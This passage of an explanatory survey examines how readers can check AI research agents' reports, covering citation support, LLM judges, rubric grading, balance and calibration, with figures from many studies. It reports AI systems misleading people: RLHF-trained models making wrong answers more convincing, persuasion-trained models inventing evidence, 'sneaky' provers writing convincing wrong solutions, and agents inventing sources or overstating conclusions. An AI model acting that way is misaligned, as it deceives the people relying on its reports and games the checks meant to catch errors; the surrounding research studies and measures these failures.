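The evidence a reader needs depends on the conclusion. If an AI claims that one of three exits has the shortest path, Fok and Weld expect a drawing to help people only if it shows the shortest path to every exit. Similarly, if a report recommends replacing the whole fleet with 40 electric buses, even a perfect calculation for that plan can't show that it's the best unless the agent also gives the costs of replacing 12 buses, or none.

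A reader could also have another AI check the report. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model can't detect errors it makes consistently, and that important decisions need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for it. The first problem is smaller when the checker is a different model with different sources. Software can check a formal mathematical proof without relying on any model's judgement, as Ding and colleagues note, but no software can do this for a claim about buses in winter.

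The argument therefore gives the official good reason to check at least the claims a report's conclusion depends on before basing an expensive decision on a report from an untested agent. It doesn't show that unchecked reports are useless.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also try to train the model to write output that is easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get grade-school maths problems right made its solutions harder to check. Later in training, many solutions became almost unintelligible, although their answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately as training went on.

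The team's remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. Let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score for solution $z$ to problem $x$, where 1 means acceptance and 0 means rejection. Ideally, the prover's own solution $h(x)$ is always correct and

$$v(x,h(x)) = 1, \qquad v(x,z) = 0 \text{ for every incorrect } z \text{ from a similar prover}$$

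The equation on the left is called completeness and the one on the right soundness. To approach them, the team repeated two steps:

1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

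The sneaky role forces the verifier to look for real errors, so the helpful prover can't succeed through style alone. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training used only a small model in place of people. The final model was as legible as the starting model and much more accurate. It was still less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

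Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easy to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easy to check without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%, but it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

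A research agent could divide the work the same way, with one model reaching a conclusion and another setting out the evidence and assumptions behind it. The training would be harder to copy, because both games need problems with known answers, and a question about a town's buses has no known answer.

More capable models aren't automatically more legible. Roytburg and colleagues studied 84,396 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models. They gave parts of each trace to weaker models and measured how often those models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its traces ranked eleventh in usefulness. This is only a tendency, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and its traces ranked first in usefulness. Shorter traces weren't necessarily more useful either. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, and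 they ranked seventh. The study tested weaker models, not human readers, but its results are a reason to doubt that cutting a report from 25 pages to two makes it easier to check.

### Training models to convince

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that are rated highly by people or by a model that imitates them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this can make wrong answers more convincing. In the study, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each one. After training with a general-purpose reward model, the model was no more accurate, but people accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training.

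In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious flaws in the experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model's input didn't include the stories. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three original set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters can't read everything either.

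The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But it suggests what can go wrong when neither the model nor its judge has the evidence, since the model can then raise its score only by sounding right. An LLM judge that grades research reports without opening their sources lacks evidence in much the same way as that reward model.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. The only substantial reward was for changing the juror's mind. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the prosecutors became worse at recognising inventions as false. Honest methods such as logical argument also worked,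 but the reward didn't favour them over invention.

The best remedy Wei and colleagues found combined instructions on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. Training the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them argue more honestly.

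## Whether citations support the claims

Suppose the report on the 40 buses has a link beside the sentence "Electric buses lose about a third of their range in winter." Before relying on it, the official could ask five questions about the link:

- Existence: is there such a source, or did the agent invent it?
- Access: does the link open?
- Topic: is the page about electric buses in winter?
- Support: does the page contain evidence that range falls by about a third?
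- Truth: is that evidence right?

Software can test whether a cited page opens and, less reliably, whether the source exists. A person or a language model has to read the page to judge whether it is on topic and supports the claim. Citation tests don't measure whether the claim is true, because that requires evidence from outside the page.

A page can be on topic without supporting the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link works and the textbook covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

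### Citation accuracy and citation recall

Two measures summarise support across a whole report:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{claims that a source cited for them supports}}{\text{claims that carry a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that a source cited for them supports}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

Suppose a page of the bus report makes ten claims that need a citation. Eight have one, and the cited sources support six of those. Citation accuracy is 6/8, or 75%, and citation recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the agent had cited sources for only its two safest claims, accuracy could have been 100%, but recall would have been at most 20%.

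*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, that answered health questions. An automatic judge found support for 5,735 of the 12,175 cited statements it could score, an accuracy of 47%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If all of those needed one, recall (the share of statements needing a citation that had a supporting one) was about 33%.

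### Sources that don't exist

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links from ten systems, mostly from 2025. When a link didn't open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, Google's deep research agent, then running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its links, and OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Another 5.2% of Google's links and 6.6% of OpenAI's led to pages that had since disappeared. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may have existed.

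Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing its links, the share confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify about a fifth of the links, mostly because websites blocked it, but in a sample of these, nearly nine in ten either worked in a real browser or were merely blocked. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

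Newer agents seem to invent fewer sources. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) ran several deep research agents five times each on a question about calcium binding. The agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no references. But when asked for the measurements in the literature, even the best agent, Opus 4.8, matched the correct values only 39.9% of the time.

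An agent can also pick up an invented reference from a paper it reads. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Real references may still be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) checked literature surveys by the research agent InternAgent-1.5 and found that about 40% of its valid citations came from unrelated fields.

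### DeepTRACE's two grids

*DeepTRACE* measures support using two matrices for each report, both with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the factual-support matrix, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$. An LLM judge, GPT-5 by default, fills in the factual-support matrix by comparing every statement with every source, including sources the statement doesn't cite.

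Here are both grids together for four statements about buses:

| Statement | Brochure | City study | Trade magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | Cited, supports | Supports | – |
| Savings on flat routes | Cited | Cited, supports | – |
| Range in winter | Cited | – | Supports |
| Time for a grid upgrade | – | – | Cited |

*DeepTRACE* calculates two of its measures from the overlap between the grids:

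$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum F_{ij}}$$

Two of the five citations in the four statements lead to a source that supports the statement, so accuracy is 40%. Accuracy would be 50% under the earlier definition, which counts claims instead of citations. There are four pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the agent cites the source in two of them, so thoroughness is 50%.

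*DeepTRACE* also reports the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. In this example, only the statement about the grid upgrade, or one in four, is unsupported. The statement about winter range isn't counted because the magazine supports it, even though the statement links only to the brochure.

The researchers put 303 questions to nine systems, with results as of August 2025. These are the figures for the deep research modes:

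| Agent | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

The paper's summary puts citation accuracy at 40–80%. The lower end probably comes from Gemini's accuracy, which is 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the results table.

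Citation accuracy isn't enough on its own. Nearly three-quarters of YouChat's citations were accurate, but only about a quarter of its relevant statements had support from any listed source. Perplexity's figures are harder to reconcile. More than half of its citations were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support, perhaps because most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The researchers also couldn't read about 15% of the sources, often because of paywalls, which may have made some statements look unsupported.

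GPT-5's thoroughness, share of relevant statements and share of necessary sources are all exactly 87.5%, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table.

### Cited but Not Verified

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured access, topic and support separately. The team, from the accounting firm PwC, gave 14 models a web search tool and drew 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Their test, published in May 2026, is therefore of models in the team's own agent, not of commercial research products. It has three steps:

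1. A program splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its links.
2. The software fetches every linked page.
3. It records whether the link opens. An LLM judge then decides whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link opens | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
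| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
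| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For every model except the three open ones (Pixtral, Llama and OSS-120B), at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39–77% supported the claim they were cited for. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages will therefore overestimate how often the cited pages support the claims.

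Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 came second. These rankings may not be very stable, though. The shares in the second column are all multiples of one-thirtieth (96.7% is 29 of 30), so each model may have answered only 30 questions.

Cited pages may match a claim's topic without supporting it partly because models sometimes link to pages they haven't used. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a RAG model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

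### Support after 2 searches and after 150

Onweller and colleagues also limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls and measured how many of their citations supported the claim:

| Most tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

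Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper gives the average drop as "approximately 42%", meaning percentage points. Throughout, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

Onweller and colleagues conclude that a model with more material is more likely to mix up its sources. That is plausible, but most of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 tool calls and between 100 and 150. The tables give no margins of error, and a report based on two calls probably has few citations to test.

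The claims may also change as a model runs more searches. After two searches, it can do little more than repeat what it found, but after 150 it can combine savings figures from three cities in one sentence and cite a page for each. The test checks each link separately, so all three could fail even though the pages together support the sentence.

Another benchmark, *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong et al., 2026), found no such collapse when agents wrote reports from fixed collections of documents. When the collections grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, citation accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 56.4% to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. The agents mainly got worse at finding the right documents. Claude's reports cited 64.7% of the necessary documents in the small collections and 48.5% in the large ones. The two benchmarks' results don't directly contradict each other, because *DR³-Eval*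 varied how much there was to search, not how often the agent searched.

### Whether the judge was too strict

Onweller and colleagues' method could make support look lower than it was. The judge of topic was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't mention a limit for the judge of support, but if the same one applied, that judge would have missed any evidence further down. The judge of support also scored uncertain cases as 0, so "unsupported" includes claims that it couldn't settle.

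The program that pairs sentences with links may also affect the results. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph has one sentence each on winter range, savings and price, and ends with a link to a price list, the first two sentences will fail the check. The agent may have meant the link only for the last sentence, but a reader couldn't tell that either.

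The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the support judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but didn't report how often it agreed with people. Leung and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The judges caught 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of change, but rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

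To see how much this matters, suppose a judge accepts 75% of sound citations and 10% of unsound ones. If 70% of an agent's citations are sound, the judge will report

$$0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 55.5\%$$

Many of the figures for the 14 models could therefore be at least ten points too low. The size of the error is uncertain because Leung and colleagues used a single report full of planted mistakes. They left about 40% of its claims unaltered, yet only 18.4% of its citations counted as sound, so the reference labels may themselves be strict.

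*Does the Citation Matter?* corrected its results because its judge was stricter than human coders. The correction raised the estimated citation support for Google's health summaries from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a wide uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%.

### Conclusions that go further than their sources

Results for the models of late 2026 mostly come from harder tests. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked only at reports' conclusions. They use "smoothing" for cases where a conclusion has real support in the cited sources but is too strong, for instance because "in flat cities" has become "in cities".

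For each conclusion, one LLM agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for exceptions, limits and contrary evidence. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (it matches the evidence) to 5 (it is fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence.

On 65 questions about AI research, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Few conclusions were entirely unsupported. One conclusion was that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with training on data from separate institutions, but the sources showed only that the method helps.

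The judge may overestimate the problem, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its scores of 3 or more. The two annotators gave identical scores just 58% of the time, so people also disagree about when a claim is too strong.

Agents often cite pages they have read only in excerpts. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and relied on search excerpts, typically about 585 characters long, for the rest. Sonnet 5 fetched 2% of its cited pages in full. Giving the models the complete documents and telling them to match their claims to the evidence reduced the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced it nearly as much.

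*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer products, scoring nine agents for evidence on a scale from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's deep research with GPT-6 got 86.09, Claude Research with Opus 5 got 69.58, and Gemini's agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash got 46.11. These scores combine the quality of the sources with how well they support the report, so 86.09 doesn't mean that 86% of the citations are sound. The scoring system matched people's judgments of which of two reports had better evidence only 58.75% of the time, its worst result on any of five qualities.

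### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from names. Researchers use similar terms for different measures and different terms for the same one:

| Study | Its term | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Citation accuracy | Citation accuracy, counted per link | 40–79% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5–97.5% |
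| Onweller and colleagues | Fact Check | Citation accuracy, counted per link | 24–77% |
| Xie and colleagues | Factual accuracy | Citation accuracy, counted per link | 42–87% |
| Xie and colleagues | Citation coverage | Necessary documents that the report cites | 22–65% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Support rate | Citation accuracy, counted per statement | 47%, or 57% corrected |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | SmoothScore of 3 or more | Conclusions materially stronger than the evidence | 23–93% |

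Results also depend on whether a test counts single statements or whole answers, because one unsupported statement can make a whole answer fail. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises a 2025 test by Wu et al. in which about 30% of single statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Across seven models, 50–90% of whole answers were not fully supported by their sources.

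Several citations can also support a claim together. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing literature surveys, uses "citation recall" to measure whether a claim's citations jointly support it, and "citation precision" to measure whether each citation contributes. A sentence about three cities, with a good citation for each, would pass this test but could fail one that checks each citation alone against the whole sentence.

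Studies of the same product can disagree. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes an analysis in which about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support. *Does the Citation Matter?*, after its correction, reports that more than four in ten cited statements lacked support. That study covers only health questions, and the two teams probably also used different standards for what counts as supported.

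Test conditions also affect the results. Xie and colleagues' agents worked with fixed documents, which a judge can always read, whereas live web pages can block the judge or change. For someone choosing an agent, comparing results within one study is therefore much more useful than comparing them between studies.

### How well judges agree with people

Nearly all these figures depend on an LLM judge. In *DeepTRACE*, the judge's decisions about support correlated at 0.62 with human labels on 100 examples. For yes-or-no labels, this correlation is roughly comparable to Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Leung and colleagues' eight judges reached kappas of 0.58 to 0.70 for support, and the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest without being clearly better.

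Agreement is higher when the judge has less to read. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge and two people compared medical claims with word-for-word quotes from the sources. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pair, so the judge agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

Agreement between the judge and human annotators is lower when the judge has to name the problem. *GANDR* (2026) asked a judge to sort legal claims into four categories, such as "miscited". The judge's kappa with two law-trained annotators was 0.275, compared with 0.846 between the annotators. The judge often identified claims that lacked full support but put them in a different category from the one the annotators chose.

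Some judges are more lenient than people, and others are stricter. In *InsightRAG*, the judge disagreed with people on 4 of 24 examples and was more lenient each time. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was stricter than one annotator and flagged 12 claims that the annotator accepted.

An average of a judge's verdicts is safer to use than a single verdict because opposite errors can cancel out, provided the errors don't mostly go in one direction. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a judge labelled 33 claims as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 as lacking enough evidence. A human expert's totals were 37, 24 and 38. The totals for supported claims are close, but the judge found over a third more refuted claims than the expert.

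### A judge as the reader's checker

The official needs verdicts on individual claims. Suppose 54 of the report's 90 citations are sound and 36 are unsound, and the official runs a judge that wrongly rejects 30% of the sound ones and catches 90% of the unsound ones. The judge flags about 48 citations, 16 of them by mistake, and passes 42, of which about 4 are unsound. Checking only the flagged citations would take four hours, compared with seven and a half for all 90. Checking only the flagged claims behind the recommendation might take a few minutes.

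This works much less well if the errors are subtle. If the judge catches only 40% of the unsound citations, it misses 22 of them, and more than a third of the citations that pass are unsound.

Legal tests suggest that such a drop is realistic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes hard cases in which a citation leads to the right court case but the wrong passage. On one set, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1% of good citations but caught only 36.5% of these errors. GPT-4o caught 60.6%, the most of any model in its basic setting, but raised more false alarms. No model had both few false alarms and a high detection rate.

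A checker does better if it can search and reread. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), agents looked for errors in legal documents. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the misquotes and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half. GPT-5 spent 38.9% of its steps returning to court opinions it had already retrieved.

An agent can catch many of its own errors if it checks its claims separately. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six systems on judging whether earlier papers had already studied a question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Removing the claims they rejected would raise the share of correct claims from about a third to nearly two-thirds.

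The official should look closer at a rejected figure before concluding that the agent made it up. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. An estimated 81% of the unsupported numbers were real results from a different experiment, measure or run. The flat city's $20,000 saving per bus is a similar case.

A citation checker would help most if it displayed the passage behind each verdict. The reader could then compare one or two sentences with the claim, which takes seconds, and overrule the checker when it is wrong. The checker should also report separately when it couldn't open a page, so that readers don't mistake a paywall for a citation error.

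## Balance, stated confidence and omissions

Even if all 90 citations pass such a check, the bus report can still mislead the council by omitting evidence that would change the recommendation. For example, the agent might give savings from three cities, each with a sound citation, and leave out a northern operator's records from a cold winter. The council could not tell from the report that those records exist.

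A report is one-sided if it gives the arguments for one answer to a disputed question and few or none for the other. A report on replacing diesel buses might describe cleaner air, quieter streets and lower fuel bills without mentioning any reason to keep diesel buses on the steep routes. A report is overconfident if it expresses more certainty than the evidence allows. "Savings will cover the higher purchase price" is overconfident if they covered it in two flat cities but not in a third.

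Readers can detect overconfidence by comparing the report's wording with its sources, but to detect an omission they need to know about evidence that isn't in the report. One-sidedness isn't always a fault, because a report that gives two answers equal space is misleading if nearly all the good evidence favours one of them.

When Xiao and colleagues ranked supporting or opposing documents first, they also classed the evidence as for, against or neutral. In 49% of runs, the average of the first two documents the agent read fell into a different class from the average of the whole collection. An agent could summarise those two documents faithfully, cite them correctly and still give the wrong overall picture. The rate is probably lower in ordinary searches, where nobody has deliberately put one side first.

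### Debate questions

*DeepTRACE* tested balance with 168 questions based on ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. The questions lean towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An LLM judge labelled each statement in the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the view the question implied.

An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. It counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and the judge also gave its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. These ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators on 100 answers. The results for deep research modes date from August 2025:

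| Agent | One-sided | Overconfident | Average statements per answer, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 141.6 |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 52.7 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30.1 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 36.7 |

The test is crude because a single opposing sentence is enough to pass, yet more than half of GPT-5's very long answers failed. Length may explain part of GPT-5's lead, since a longer answer has more chances to include an opposing sentence. The test also ignores the strength of the evidence, so an agent could pass by adding a bad argument for the weaker side.

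The overconfidence figures are also easy to misread, because they count only answers that are both one-sided and confident. Copilot scored 0% because its tone was cautious, although its answers were almost always one-sided. Perplexity's ordinary search was one-sided on more than 83% of the questions and nearly always very confident, so its deep research mode seems to have changed the tone more than the balance.

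The wording of a question can also affect the balance of a report. In one example, GPT-5's deep research gave one-sided answers to two versions of the same debate question, one framed in favour and one against. The official should therefore ask whether the town should replace its buses, not why it should.

*Super Research* (2026) proposes an objectivity score, which checks a report's certainty and its evidence for each side against a reference map of the evidence on the question. An agent would lose points for presenting a heavily debated topic as settled. However, someone has to build the map, and the score can't detect that a report omits evidence if the map lacks it too.

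### Grading completeness with rubrics

Researchers usually measure completeness with a rubric that lists the points a good report should contain. A rubric for the bus question might list purchase price, savings, winter range, battery replacement, the grid connection and other towns' experience. A report that covers four of these six is 67% complete.

The best-known grading method comes from Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, the set of 100 tasks that many later studies reuse. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes criteria for comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, and gives each a weight. It then scores the report alongside a reference report, because judges tended to give every report a high score when they saw it alone. The final score is

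$$S = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A report as good as the reference scores 50 on the benchmark. If the reference is rated 8 and the report 6, the benchmark score is 43. In the first results, from spring 2025, Google's agent scored 48.9, OpenAI's 47.0, Perplexity's 42.3 and xAI's 40.2.

Google's agent also wrote the reference reports, so its score mostly shows that it did about as well as it had before. A Gemini model also wrote the criteria and judged the reports. If Gemini models tend to overlook a topic, that topic could be missing from both the reference reports and the criteria, and no agent would lose points for omitting it.

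*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relied on people for its criteria. It scored every report on 101 rubric items derived from 80 published standards for expert reports. For each of 50 tasks, a specialist also listed the content that an adequate report must include. Deep research agents did well on structure and style but scored only 4.2 to 4.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request. GPT-5.2 scored 5.5 without searching the web.

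Han and colleagues suggest that a lot of outside material can make the argument less clear. The tasks may also favour models that don't search, because they come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions depend more on expert knowledge than on recent facts. Agents did particularly badly at stating what their reports cover, leave out and assume.

Wu and colleagues designed *CompareDR* for cases where two reports both meet the requirements but one is more useful. For example, one report on Japan's market for older consumers estimated total demand and its uncertainty, while another described different groups of buyers. The benchmark has 40 tasks and 1,099 criteria that people reviewed in advance. An LLM judge uses 776 of them to score each report separately and 323 to compare reports in pairs. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

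| Agent | Covers what the task requires | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-6 | 93.1 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| LongCat | 93.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Claude, Opus 5 | 86.7 | 52.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemini, 3.7 Flash | 81.3 | 35.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen, 3.8 Max | 70.2 | 16.1 | 38.5 |

The best agents now cover nearly everything on the list, and agents appear to differ much more in reasoning than in coverage. Part of that contrast arises because reasoning is scored by comparing each report with the others, which spreads out the agents' scores.

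### How far graders agree with experts

One way to test a grader is to check how often it prefers the same report as a human expert. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, did this for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. Their results and those of the three benchmarks above vary widely:

| Study | Grader agrees with people | People agree with each other |
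|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Han and colleagues | 84% | 79% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 86.3% | – |

Where both figures exist, graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. The rows aren't comparable, though, because agreement depends partly on how ties are scored. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement whenever only one of two experts declared a tie. Giving half credit for those cases raises agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. Agreement is also higher when the reports differ more in quality.

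A grader can agree with people about which report is better and still miss omissions. In two smaller tests, Hwang and colleagues compared the grader's completeness score with experts' overall preferences, and the two matched only 25% of the time. When experts rated completeness itself, the match rose to about 59%. People apparently choose reports for reasons other than completeness.

Graders can also miss changes that make a report worse. Wu and colleagues had an AI model revise 40 reports, and people confirmed whether each revision was better, worse or equivalent. The grader recognised 32 of the 40 better revisions but only 19 of the 40 worse ones. A grader that misses about half of the worse revisions is a weak safeguard, though not all of these revisions involved omissions.

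Graders seem to lack a specialist's knowledge of what should be in the report. Han and colleagues found that adding the 101 general items to the instructions didn't bring LLM judges closer to experts, but adding the specialist's list for the task raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.73. Similarly, the grader that Hwang and colleagues tested agreed with 65% of choices by people who knew the general area, but with 57% of choices by people judging questions about their own specialities. That gap could be due to chance, as the percentages come from 60 and 75 comparisons on different questions.

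Graders are more consistent when they have a specific point to look for. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two graders agreed fairly well on whether reports covered listed points, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed much less on general rules about validity. For a rule on "source qualifications", one grader flagged 341 of 9,196 questions and the other flagged 25, with only 8 flagged by both.

### What a list written in advance can't catch

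A rubric can't include what its author doesn't know. An expert on electric buses might list winter range but omit a particular depot's weak grid connection or a study published after the rubric was finished. A grader could also mark winter range as covered because the report mentions it, even if the savings estimate doesn't account for it.

Experts also make mistakes when they decide what is true. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims in reports on their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the rest, most of them containing planted errors, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds in which AI agents challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided who was right. Rubrics might also improve if graders could propose missing points and experts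 decided whether to add them.

Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from the evidence. For each task, they checked by hand which web pages were necessary, mixed them with misleading and irrelevant pages, and wrote a question that required the necessary ones. They could then identify exactly what a report left out. This works for testing agents, but nobody can give the official a complete list of the relevant pages on the open web.

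The official can get a rough idea of what a report is missing by running the agent twice and comparing the results. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that the same prompt produced markedly different reports from the same product, and that a single report captured only a fraction of the relevant literature. If the second report on buses mentions winter range and the first doesn't, the official has found an omission, but the comparison can't reveal evidence that both reports miss.

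### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be true. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort $n$ claims into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are correct:

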